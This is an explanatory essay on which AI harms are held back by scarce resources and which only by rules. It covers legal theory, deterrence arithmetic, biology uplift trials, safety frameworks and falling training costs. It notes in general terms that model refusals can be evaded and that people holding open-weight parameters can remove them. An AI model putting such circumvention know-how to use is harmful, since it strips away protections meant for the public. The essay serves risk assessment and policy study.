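# Which AI risks are limited by resource barriers and which only by rules

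## What is the difference between a resource barrier and a rule?

People can use artificial intelligence (AI) to defraud, spy on, attack or kill others, and some researchers expect AI systems to do damage without being asked to. How likely these harms are depends partly on resource barriers and rules. A resource barrier is something scarce that a harmful act requires, such as a great deal of computing power, a rare material, years of laboratory training or the help of many colleagues. A rule is a law, contract, company policy or social norm that forbids an act. Some harmful acts require little more than a laptop and an internet connection, and most people who could commit them refrain because a rule forbids it. The difference matters because AI makes some scarce resources cheap, especially skilled labour, and it can do so even when the law stays the same.

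Legal scholars worked out much of the theory behind this distinction long before chatbots became a concern, using everyday examples from privacy and copyright.

### Fences and court files

A landowner who wants to keep strangers off a field can rely on trespass law or put up a fence. *Structural Rights in Privacy* (Surden, 2007) uses this example to show that a law and a physical barrier can serve the same purpose. Under trespass law alone, anyone can still walk across the field, though they may face legal consequences later if somebody notices, complains and proves the case. A fence makes crossing harder at the time, even at night when the owner is away.

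His other example is American court files, which are public and sometimes contain social security numbers and bank details. When the files existed only on paper, a stranger who wanted one person's details had to travel to the records office, ask a clerk for the boxes and read through thousands of pages. Hardly anyone did. Then courts put searchable documents on public websites. The files were already public, but putting them online removed a protection that nobody had designed and that had been a side effect of keeping them on paper.

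The US Supreme Court had already relied on this side effect in 1989, when it let the FBI withhold a living man's rap sheet from journalists. The FBI had compiled this record of his arrests from many places. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which lost the case, the Court reasoned that the information was "practically obscure" even though it was available elsewhere.

AI has since weakened that obscurity. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to identify people who write online under pseudonyms. It identified users of the forum Hacker News with high precision from their profiles and conversations alone, work that would take a human investigator hours. Those users had relied, mostly without thinking about it, on nobody having that much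 time to spare. Lermen and colleagues conclude that practical obscurity no longer protects them.

### Four things that regulate behaviour

Surden was building on the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, whose *The Laws of Cyberspace* (1998) describes four constraints on what people do. Law threatens punishment after the act, such as jail for not paying taxes. Social norms also work through punishment, but the community imposes it rather than a court. Markets constrain through price. The fourth constraint, which Lessig calls architecture, is the world as a person finds it, whether or not other people made it that way. For example, a wall limits what someone can know about the other side of a room, and a library without a ramp keeps out a reader in a wheelchair. Software is also architecture, since a site that requires a password shuts out people who don't have one.

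In a footnote to *The Law of the Horse*, Lessig (1999) distinguishes law, norms, markets and architecture by when they constrain people. Law works through punishment after the event. Norms work partly that way and partly because people have absorbed them. Markets and architecture constrain people at the moment they act: "one doesn't walk through a brick wall only to be punished later on."

Surden adds a division within architecture, which he renames structure. Explicit structural constraints are things people build to stop a behaviour, such as a fence or an encryption scheme. Latent structural constraints are by-products of the state of technology that happen to make an act too difficult to be common. The paper archive is one example. Another, when he wrote, was the price of reading a stranger's DNA without permission to learn which diseases the person was prone to. He called that constraint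 "rather fragile" because the technology was moving so fast.

Surden's explicit constraint is a built barrier, and his latent constraint is a resource barrier. Market prices are also resource barriers, because a would-be offender who cannot afford the equipment can no more use it than one who cannot find it. Law, norms, contracts and company policies are rules.

### Why a resource barrier can vanish without a repeal

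Surden compares constraints by two properties. Violability is the degree to which a person can do what the constraint is meant to prevent. Self-enforcement is the constraint's capacity to prevent violations without police or judges. In his example, a legal speed limit is highly violable because a driver can exceed it at any time and is punished only if caught. If a car's computer prevents it from going faster than 100 miles an hour, that limit has low violability and enforces itself, at least until somebody learns to bypass the computer.

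On both counts structure looks like the better protection, and Surden says that a right resting on it can be stronger than a legal right. But he also finds a weakness in it. Structure protects by making an act difficult or expensive, so anything that reduces the effort or expense weakens it, and a great many new technologies are built to reduce them. The loss also tends to be abrupt, because the protection stops almost everyone while the act is difficult and almost no one once it is easy. If a statute had protected the secrets in the court files, repealing it would have required a bill, a debate and a vote, and the people who stood to lose would have heard about it. An engineer working on something else can remove a structural protection without any of that process.

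Copyright law assumed that copying a book was slow and needed expensive machinery. Photocopiers, personal computers and the internet removed that difficulty, and publishers tried to recreate it by putting digital locks on their files. Kaminski (2021), in *Technological “Disruption” of the Law’s Imagined Scene*, finds the same pattern in the origins of American privacy law. Before cheap cameras, someone who wanted to circulate a stranger's likeness had to draw it, which took time and skill, and there was no gossip press to buy the drawing. The law had scarcely needed privacy claims, and in 1890 it still had none. That year the lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis called for some because of "instantaneous photographs" and the newspapers that printed them. In Kaminski's account, technology can upset the balance a law depended on even if the law itself doesn't change.

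Built barriers erode too. Kaminski points out that a garden fence does nothing against a camera on a drone.

She also records the objection that this way of arguing is conservative. It assumes that someone had got the balance right just before the new technology arrived, when often the old difficulty was an accident that blocked good uses along with bad ones. Surden concedes that structural constraints stop some harmless and even desirable conduct, as laws do, and he advises lawmakers who replace a lost constraint to forbid only what they know to be undesirable. So the loss of a resource barrier is a reason to examine what people can now do, but it is not by itself a good reason to forbid all of it.

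### The arithmetic of deterrence

The economist Gary Becker supplied the standard account of when a rule works. In Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, a person commits an offence if the expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring in some other activity. Becker writes the expected utility of an offence as

EU = p · U(Y − f) + (1 − p) · U(Y)

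where Y is the offender's income from the offence, including any satisfaction, p is the probability of conviction, f is the punishment expressed in money, and U converts money into utility. Suppose the person is indifferent to risk, so that U is simply the amount of money. The expression then shrinks to Y − pf. Now split Y into the gross gain B and the cost C of carrying out the act, and count in C whatever the person gives up by not doing something else. The person acts if

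B > C + p · f

The resource barrier is C. The law's deterrent is p times f, the chance of punishment times its severity. The same formula covers norms, with f as the disgrace and p as the chance of discovery.

An example with invented numbers shows how a resource barrier and a rule interact. A dishonest debt collector would gain $300 from a stranger's bank details, which are in a court file. Using court files this way is illegal and carries a $10,000 fine, but only one offender in 500 ever pays it, so the expected penalty is $20. While the files are on paper, the search takes $2,000 worth of time. The total expected cost is $2,020, so the collector doesn't search. Then the court puts its files online, which cuts the cost of the search to $5 but doesn't change the fine or the chance of paying it. The total falls to $25, and the collector goes ahead.

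Before the change, the law supplied $20 of the $2,020 deterrent, about 1 per cent. An outside observer could not have seen this and would naturally have credited the law for the small number of offences. For the law alone to stop the collector, the expected penalty would have to exceed $295. That would require a fine of nearly $150,000 or a conviction rate of about 3 per cent, roughly fifteen times the old rate.

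In practice the conviction rate is more likely to fall. Becker measures the output of police and courts by the number of convictions, which equals the conviction rate times the number of offences. If their budget allows a fixed number of convictions, the rate must fall as offences multiply. Suppose that in the paper years 500 people had enough at stake to make the search worthwhile, and the courts convicted one of them a year. If 50,000 people now search and the courts still convict one a year, the expected penalty is 20 cents. Harsher sentences may not help much, since the studies of seven American felonies that Becker cites found that the number of offences usually depended more on the probability of conviction than on the size of the punishment.

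The two terms also constrain different people. The expected penalty is whatever the offender believes it is, so it may be close to zero for someone who expects to die in the attempt, someone who lives where no court will pursue the case, or a government that writes its own laws. C still applies to all of them. This is the main reason people who study catastrophic weapons care so much about materials and skill, and rather less about the criminal code.

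AI affects the formula mostly through C. Researchers measure this effect as uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the best tools they would otherwise have, usually the internet. If a search engine already gives a person everything the task needs, a chatbot that gives the same thing provides no uplift, even if its answers look alarming.

### What counts as a resource

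The scarce things that matter for AI risks fall under a few headings:

- Compute, meaning the chips and the electricity that it takes to train an AI model or to run one.
- Data, when the act depends on information that the actor would have to collect, buy or steal.
- Skill. Part of any skill is knowledge that fits in a manual. Another part is tacit knowledge, know-how that is hard to write down and that people usually gain by practice or from colleagues, like a surgeon's sense of how hard to pull. A text can pass on the manual quickly, and whether it can pass on the rest is a question for experiments.
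- Materials and equipment, which have to exist in some place and reach the actor physically.
- Labour, in the sense of hours of work. The clerk's boxes were a labour barrier, and so were the investigator's hours that protected pseudonyms.
- Cooperation, which is easy to confuse with labour. A scheme that needs a hundred workers has to pay a hundred wages, and it also has to get through a hundred people without one of them refusing or calling a journalist. A machine that does their work removes both obstacles.

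A rich group can buy most of these resources, some faster than others. It can have computing power next week, but it may need years to acquire tacit knowledge unless it can hire people who already have it.

### The sorting test

To tell whether an act is limited by a resource barrier or only by rules, suppose that every law and policy against it lapsed, and ask what the actor would still lack. Anything still missing, such as a trained team or a rare material, is a resource barrier. If nothing is missing, only rules were holding the actor back. When files were on paper, the debt collector would have lacked the several days needed to read them even with no law to fear, but now that they are online he lacks nothing.

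The thought experiment suspends only the laws that forbid the harmful act or restrict what goes into it. Ordinary property and commerce carry on. Lessig observes that markets rest on property and contract law, and if those laws lapsed too, the actor could take what he wanted from a warehouse and very little would count as scarce. The answer also depends on the actor and the date. A national laboratory and a teenager lack different things, and what a teenager lacks in 2026 may be for sale in 2028.

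Built barriers are hard to classify. A fence still stands after trespass law lapses. But if the policy of keeping people out has lapsed too, nobody repairs the fence, and the owner has no reason to keep the gate shut. A built barrier can outlast the decision behind it for a while, and during that time it restrains people as a resource barrier would.

### Mixed cases

Many of the obstacles that matter most for AI are rules that work by making something scarce or difficult. Lessig illustrates this with cigarettes. A government that wants less smoking can ban it, which regulates smokers directly. It can also tax cigarettes to raise their price, pay for advertisements to encourage disapproval of smoking, or order manufacturers to cut the nicotine so that cigarettes are less addictive. These measures affect smokers indirectly, through the market, social norms or the design of the product.

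An export control is like the cigarette tax. When a government forbids companies to sell advanced chips to buyers in a certain country, the seller faces a rule with penalties and the buyer faces a shortage. The sorting test splits this shortage in two. If the control lapsed, the buyer would still have to pay for the chips and wait for them, because few factories can make them. That part of the shortage is a resource barrier, and the rest would disappear with the control. Advances in manufacturing can defeat the resource barrier, while smuggling or a change of government can defeat the control. The control also depends on the resource barrier, because a government can ration a chip that few factories can make much more easily than a text that anyone can copy.

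A model's refusal is a built barrier that depends on a rule, and it can be violated. Developers train their models to decline certain requests, and many add filters and account checks. Together these are the model's safeguards. To the user, a refusal resembles a car that cannot exceed 100 miles an hour, because it operates before any harm occurs and no police officer has to be present. But it exists because a company adopted a policy. The company can drop that policy in its next release, and a competitor may never have had one. Some people may also be able to get around the barrier. Lessig wrote that people do not choose whether to obey software in general, but he made an exception: "hackers might choose, but hackers are special."

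With open-weight models the exception covers far more people. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Someone who has the parameters can alter the refusals too, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The only remaining safeguards are the licence and the law, plus the skill and computing power needed to make the alteration. So a refusal can be a fairly solid obstacle when a model runs only on its developer's servers, but a weak one when people have downloaded the model.

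### Is the difference only one of degree?

One could object that resource barriers and rules belong on a single scale. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Levels of Friction* sets out seven levels. An activity is automatic or subsidised at level 0, legal and easy at level 1, available but annoying at level 2, and illegal or tricky at level 3. Level 4 covers crimes that the authorities work hard to stop, such as murder, and level 5 covers those they would do almost anything to stop, such as terrorism. Level 6 is physical impossibility. Mowshowitz puts legal and practical obstacles on the same scale and focuses on how easy an activity is and what happens to people who try it. On this view, an annoying procedure can restrain people more than a prohibition that nobody enforces.

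Much of this is right. The deterrence formula adds C to the expected penalty in the same units, and a person deciding whether to act has no reason to care which is larger. Surden also treats law as one of several ways to make conduct more burdensome. Resource barriers below level 6 do the same, and someone with enough money or patience can usually overcome them.

Mowshowitz's main point is that small changes of degree can also have large effects. When American states let sports betting move from level 2 to level 1, ads for it soon appeared on billboards and in broadcasts, and participation rose sharply. He expects AI to move many activities to lower levels in the same way. Employers who advertise software jobs already receive huge numbers of AI-assisted applications, and he thinks courts may be overwhelmed if filing a lawsuit becomes as easy. He writes that a change in the level of friction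 can change an activity in kind. This happens because other people had built their habits around the old level, as employers had when they read every application.

Resource barriers and rules therefore differ in what would change them, not in how strongly they restrain people. Take two harmful acts that both stand at level 4 today, equally rare and difficult. One is rare because it takes a team of specialists several years. The other takes an afternoon, but is rare because the police reliably catch those who do it. A new AI model that does specialists' work at a hundredth of the price would immediately bring the first act down the ladder and leave the second roughly where it was. A cut in the police budget would do the reverse. The ladder shows where both acts stand now, but predicting where they will stand in two years requires knowing which obstacle keeps each one rare.

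## How can one tell whether a barrier is eroding?

As the debt collector's case showed, one cannot tell from a low number of offences which obstacle keeps it low. Researchers use four kinds of evidence to find out whether AI is eroding a barrier: the price of the scarce resource, AI models' test scores, experiments with volunteers, and reports of what offenders have done.

### Prices, benchmarks and incidents

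Price is the most direct measure, because it is a large part of C in the deterrence formula. Ten years of prices for a piece of equipment are enough to work out when a given budget became large enough to buy it. A fall in price matters only if it brings the price below what somebody would pay. If the cost of searching the court files had fallen from $2,000 to $500, a collector with $300 to gain still would not have searched them. Prices also exist only for things that people trade openly. Tacit knowledge has no list price, and the catalogue price of a restricted material is a poor guide to what it would cost a buyer whom no supplier will serve.

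Developers score models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Benchmarks are easy to rerun on every new model, but they do not test whether a person could ask the model the right questions and act on its answers. A low score is therefore more informative than a high one. A model that knows less than specialists about their own work is unlikely to replace their advice, and companies used to rule out biological risks on that ground. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, points out that this argument no longer worked from early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Such a score does not show whether a novice could use the answers.

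Models have scored low again on some harder benchmarks. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests whether models can produce complete designs for experiments in molecular biology. The strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 27 per cent of the time on tasks that called for a full protocol. It rarely failed for lack of basic knowledge. A typical failed plan looked complete and well reasoned but contained a mistake that only someone who already knew what the experiment required could have spotted.

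Incident reports are the only evidence about real offenders, but they leave out everyone who escaped notice and seldom reveal whether the offender would have managed without AI. An absence of incidents is also weak evidence that a barrier is holding. If 20 groups have attempted something and all have failed, the true chance of success could still be as high as 14 per cent per attempt, since at that rate 20 failures in a row would happen about one time in twenty. Cybersecurity has detailed catalogues of attackers' methods, but Zhang (2026) objects in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that their compilers work backwards from observed attacks. A developer about to release a model needs to reason about people who have not acted yet, perhaps because they have lacked the ability.

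### Inside an uplift trial

An uplift trial tests the person and the model together. In Massachusetts in the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site ran the largest one in a wet lab, a laboratory where people handle biological or chemical materials. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 novices worked for eight weeks on five laboratory tasks that together represented the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

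The organisers advertised at universities, on social media and at community events, and accepted adults with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for finishing. Most of the recruits were undergraduates. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift studies, and heard that such studies have to use students and professionals in place of real attackers, who have different motives and constraints.

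Everyone then took the same four-hour course in using chatbots, so that the groups would not differ in training. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to a group with AI and the internet, and 76 to a group with the internet alone. Random assignment makes the groups similar in talent and diligence, apart from chance differences, so a large difference in results probably comes from the AI.

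The meaning of "uplift" in a study depends on what the control group is allowed to use. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the control group's laptops and on the network. They also blocked email and messaging, and let participants read discussion forums but not post questions. A control group like this is hard to maintain because anyone can open a chatbot at home. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed contrasted this with a drug trial, where patients who don't get the drug probably can't obtain it elsewhere. In Active Site's exit survey, four of the 76 control participants admitted occasionally using AI, and excluding them did not change the conclusions.

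Some developers compare their model with a rival's. Reflection gave ten novices its model Beam and ten others a rival model, Kimi K3, and asked them for written plans. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. This design addresses whether releasing Beam would add to the risk when Kimi K3 is already available. It cannot measure uplift over the internet alone, because nobody worked without AI.

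Researchers also have to decide what counts as success. Active Site registered in advance that its main measure would be completion of all three core tasks. Staff checked completion by testing what participants had made. Two couriers mixed the samples from both groups before handing them over, so that the assessors could not tell who had used AI. The participants knew whether they had used AI, and their expectations may have affected how hard they tried.

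Many trials test only written answers, which is quicker and safer but leaves out tacit knowledge. Results on written tasks can differ greatly from results in the lab. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices with AI far outperformed an internet-only group on computer-based tasks, whereas Active Site found no significant difference on its main measure in the lab.

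The last choice is whether to leave the models' safeguards on. Active Site used versions without safety classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous requests. A trial with the filters off measures how the model's knowledge affects the skill barrier, which matters if people can download the model or get round its refusals. Leaving them on measures the skill barrier and the built barrier together, as an ordinary customer would meet them. A company that tested only with the filters on could wrongly conclude that the model has no useful knowledge, when in fact the filters had blocked it.

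### How small an effect can a trial detect?

Suppose each group has 75 people and 6 per cent succeed without AI. That is four or five people, and by luck alone another 75 might produce two successes or seven. The difference between the two groups' success rates varies by chance with a standard error of

SE = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ]

where p₁ is the unaided success rate, p₂ the rate with AI, and n the number of people in each group. Researchers commonly accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when AI has no effect. They also want at least an 80 per cent chance of noticing a real effect of the size they care about. That second chance is the trial's statistical power. If the test looks only for improvement, these two requirements mean that the true difference must be about 2.5 standard errors.

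The smallest improvement this trial can reliably detect is roughly a tripling, from 6 to 19 per cent. The standard error for that change is 5.3 percentage points, so reliable detection requires a difference of about 13 points, which matches the actual difference. For a doubling, from 6 to 12 per cent, the standard error is 4.6 points and the required difference is about 11.6 points, but the actual difference is only 6. The trial would detect a true doubling only about 36 per cent of the time, and raising that to 80 per cent would take about 280 people in each group.

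Hong and colleagues chose the group sizes for Active Site's trial on the assumption that 18.8 per cent of participants would succeed without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. Only 6.6 per cent of the internet group and 5.2 per cent of the AI group succeeded. They calculated afterwards that the trial had 36 per cent power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73 per cent power to detect a tripling. The result is good evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, but it is compatible with a moderate one.

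One remedy is to count partial progress, since more people complete an early step than a whole sequence, but an early step may matter little for safety. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports on a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, goes further and recommends replacing formal hypothesis tests with a detailed description of how AI changes what people do. Such a description is useful to people designing safeguards, who need to know where the help came from. A company deciding whether to release a model still needs an estimate of the size of the effect, even if the range is wide.

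### What METR learned from running one

METR worked with Active Site on the trial and drew five lessons from it. The first is that a rigorous trial takes many weeks, while companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and deploying it. Four new frontier models came out while this trial was running. METR therefore proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year, to check whether the benchmarks that companies run on every model still predict anything. If a trial produces worrying results, a company that keeps its model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards afterwards, but this doesn't work for open-weight models.

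Money was less of an obstacle than METR thought people would assume. The trial cost $1.9 million, while LAB-Bench, a well-known biology benchmark, cost $2.9 million. Skilled staff were harder to find than money, and the trial needed four people for more than a year. METR also warns that the most worrying questions will need harder studies. Active Site tested whether novices could do laboratory work, but a trial of whether AI helps teams of experts design something new would have to recruit the experts and define success at a task nobody has done before.

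METR's fourth lesson is that a trial may understate what people will eventually do with the same model. Participants were still learning to use the tools, and 40 per cent of the AI group never showed the model a photograph of their work. Outside developers may also take months to build software that makes a model more useful. The fifth lesson is therefore that companies should develop safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, because the filters take months to build.

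Results also go out of date because the models change. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the chat transcripts from Active Site's trial and found that the mid-2025 models made several serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. The trial is still a sound measurement of mid-2025 models, but it is probably too reassuring as a guide to late 2026.

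Even within a single trial, the models may change. Participants in Active Site's trial gained access to GPT-5 in the seventh week. A researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues saw a model start refusing more requests after an update, and had no way to go back to the earlier version.

Researchers can compare each new model with the previous one instead of with a group working without AI, which is an increasingly artificial condition. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) made this comparison on a programming task. People using the newer model, Claude Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. But a series of small gains can hide a large total. Five releases, each making novices 20 per cent more successful than the one before, would multiply their success by about 2.5, although no single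 comparison would look alarming. Researchers still need a fixed reference point, such as novices without AI, to measure how far a barrier has fallen since the beginning.

### From one step to the whole act

A trial usually covers part of a harmful act, and the rest has to go right as well. The simplest way to put the parts together is to treat the act as a chain and multiply the chance of success at each step:

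P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃

Suppose an act has three steps, and someone who attempts it has a 0.5 chance of getting through the first, 0.1 for the second and 0.2 for the third. The chance of completing the act is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.01. An AI model that raises the chance of passing the first step to 0.9 raises the total to 0.018. If it instead raises the chance for the second step to 0.3, the total becomes 0.03. Help with the second step has the larger effect, even though it adds only 20 percentage points against 40 for the first, because the second step is the bottleneck. Perfect help with that step could multiply the total by ten, whereas perfect help with the first could only double it.

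Legitimate science has bottlenecks too. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that found researchers use AI a lot but get less help from it in the laboratory.

The number of people who try is a separate factor. If 100 people attempt the act and each has a 0.01 chance of success, the expected number of successes is one. If AI persuades another 200 to try, without making any of them better at it, the expected number is three, the same as if the second step had risen to 0.3. If both happen, it is nine. An uplift trial cannot measure this factor, because the organisers recruit the participants, pay them and tell them what to attempt.

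In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked forecasters and specialists to suppose that a later version of Active Site's trial found a fivefold uplift, with 25 per cent of the AI group succeeding against 5 per cent of the internet group. Their median forecast of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 then rose from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent. The forecast risk only slightly more than doubled, partly because it covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks. The forecasters also seem to have thought that other obstacles would stop many of the newly skilled people.

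### Where the multiplication goes wrong

The formula is exact if each number is the chance of passing a step for people who have already passed the earlier ones. Analysts rarely have such numbers and tend to take each step's rate from a different group of people. Multiplying those rates assumes that success at one step is unrelated to success at the next, but someone patient and careful enough for one difficult step is more likely to manage another. In the extreme case, everyone who can pass the hardest step can also pass the rest, and the chance of completing the example above is 0.1, ten times the product.

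A general AI model might also improve the chance of success at every step, whereas a specialist in one field improves only one. If it makes each step one and a half times as likely to succeed, the chances become 0.75, 0.15 and 0.3, and the total rises from 0.01 to about 0.034, more than the 0.03 reached by tripling the second step alone. However, a model that many people use can give them all the same wrong advice, which keeps their chances lower until a new version corrects it.

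Something like this happened in one of Active Site's tasks. Rodriguez and colleagues tracked the 77 people in the AI group. Sixty asked for materials, 33 of them used the right ones, 29 of those also chose the right method, and 12 finished. The original analysis had counted 56 people as having chosen correctly, because the right materials were somewhere among those they requested. On that count, about 21 per cent succeeded at the hands-on work, which made manual skill look like the bottleneck. On the new count, 12 out of 29 succeeded, or 41 per cent, and much of the failure is attributed to choices that people made on a screen. If AI had got those choices right for all 60, and 41 per cent had then succeeded, about 25 people would have finished. That is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been more capable at the bench. Still, where the bottleneck appears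 to be can depend on how an analyst separates two steps.

A chain also describes only one route. Even if a trial finds no uplift on that route, people may still find another route, or pay somebody to do the step they can't do themselves.

### What company safety frameworks count

Many AI developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. Several obstacles in a typical chain, such as money, materials and laboratory access, lie outside the model. Zhang examined how twelve developers' frameworks, as of April 2026, describe the people who might misuse a model for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

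Most of the descriptions concern the attacker's skill. OpenAI refers to novices with "a basic relevant technical background", and Microsoft to experts with doctorates. Fewer descriptions mention resources, and those usually give no figures. Google DeepMind, for example, refers to "low to medium resourced actors" but does not define the term. Magic, a small developer, is unusually exact about cyberattacks, describing a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power, which a later reader could check against current prices. Meta's April 2026 framework comes closest to covering all the outside barriers, as it considers an attacker's costs and access to computing power, restricted materials and laboratories. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia do not describe an attacker at all.

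The tests behind the frameworks treat outside barriers differently. Active Site gave its novices a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, which in the chain model amounts to setting the probability of obtaining them to 1. This isolates skill, but it means the trial's success rate does not measure the chance that a novice would succeed starting without a laboratory or materials.

In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), Amazon researchers had volunteers write plans that included acquiring resources. One group worked with AI from the start, another worked without it, and a third wrote a plan alone and revised it with AI the next day, so the researchers could separate help with creating a plan from help with improving one. Specialists who did not know which volunteers had used AI scored each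 step and the plan as a whole. The researchers decided in advance how large an effect would count. But the volunteers never had to obtain anything, so the results reflect the strength of the material barrier only as the specialists judged it.

A company can reasonably give weight to barriers that it doesn't control, because a model that removes one obstacle out of five is less dangerous than a model that removes the last one. But to do this consistently, the company has to say how much risk it will accept, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that few do. The paper scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and every company scored below 25 per cent on defining its risk tolerance. Several have since revised their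 frameworks.

Stelling and colleagues add that a company may need new protections even when its model has not changed, because conditions outside the company have. A company that relies on suppliers to refuse suspicious orders, but reassesses the risk only when it releases a new model, could go a year without learning that a supplier has stopped checking.

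## Does the cost of compute and data still limit who has dangerous AI?

A person who wants to do harm with AI needs a capable enough model, and how hard it is to get one depends on whether they train it themselves or run one that already exists. Training a frontier model, one more capable than any before it, takes a data centre that costs billions of dollars. Training a model to a level that the frontier passed a year or two ago costs much less, and running a model that somebody else has trained costs even less. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, writes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, while a single cluster of a few chips can run the finished model.

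### Cheaper training helps the leaders too

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how a capability can spread to more and more people while the richest developers stay ahead. In their model, a developer spends i dollars and gets f_h(i) computing operations for the money. Training then turns those operations into performance, at a rate that depends on the algorithms, f_a. Performance is therefore

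p = f_a(f_h(i))

Training an AI model to a given level of performance gets cheaper over time because hardware and algorithms improve. From 2006 to 2021, the computing power a dollar could buy doubled about every two years. From 2012 to 2022, better algorithms halved the number of operations needed to reach a given accuracy in image recognition every nine months. As a result, training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

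The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance each year, so an improvement that lets a small company reproduce last year's best model also lets the richest company train a better one. Pilz and colleagues conclude that new capabilities, including dangerous ones, will usually appear first among the largest investors and then spread. These investors have also been raising their spending faster than everyone else and keeping their best algorithms secret, which widens their lead.

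The gap matters less when performance has a ceiling. Software could read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy by the early 2000s, and spending more has barely improved it since. Many harmful uses have a similar practical ceiling. For example, a fraudster who needs a convincing email gains little from a model that can also prove theorems. Once cheap models can write the email, the size of the leaders' advantage makes no difference to the fraudster, though the leaders may be able to use their better models for defence.

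### From $100 million to $1 million

Suppose that training a model with some dangerous capability costs $100 million today, and that the cost falls by a factor r every year. The number of years until it costs $1 million is

t = log(100) / log(r)

The most recent estimate of r comes from *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by the research group Epoch AI in February 2026. The estimate is that the computing power needed to train a model to a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. At tenfold a year, a capability that initially costs $100 million would cost $10 million after one year and $1 million after two.

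Other estimates give very different dates. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett also works, looked only at the models that had reached each capability level with the least compute. It found that the compute needed to reach a given level fell 16-fold a year by one method and 60-fold by another. GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of that price, which implies a slower fall of about 3.2-fold a year.

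| Yearly fall in cost | Basis | Years from $100 million to $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 6.6 |
| 3.2× | GPT-3's price, 2020 to 2022 | 4.0 |
| 10× | Epoch AI's best guess | 2.0 |
| 16× | MIRI, lower figure | 1.7 |
| 50× | High end of Epoch AI's range | 1.2 |
| 60× | MIRI, higher figure | 1.1 |

Epoch AI and MIRI measured compute rather than dollar cost. If the computing power a dollar buys also keeps growing at its past rate, doubling every two years, the tenfold estimate becomes about fourteenfold in dollars and the wait falls to 21 months.

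There are also reasons to expect a longer wait. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 came from two innovations that help large training runs more than small ones. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In the paper's experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older design in a tiny training run and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times as large. A developer on a small budget therefore gains less from these innovations, so the cost of catching up may fall more slowly than the headline rate suggests.

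The $1 million covers only the final training run. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. Someone copying an old result can skip some of the experiments, but still needs engineers who can keep a large training run going. Two years is a reasonable central guess for the training bill alone, and the cost of the whole project will take longer to fall to $1 million.

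The leaders will also advance during those two years. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). If that continues, and better algorithms and data make training ten times as efficient each year, the leaders' largest runs in two years will use 25 times as much compute 100 times as efficiently, which is equivalent to 2,500 times the compute of today's runs. By the time the developer with $1 million has today's dangerous capability, the leaders will have systems that nobody has tested yet.

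### Who owns the chips

At the frontier, compute is still a resource barrier, and it is getting higher. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. That is growth of 2.5 times a year, down from roughly six times in 2023. In January 2026, Epoch AI published data that put the world's total AI computing power above the equivalent of 15 million H100s, an Nvidia chip commonly used as the unit of measurement (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*).

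According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. So the world can run many more copies of a model than you would estimate from chip sales alone.

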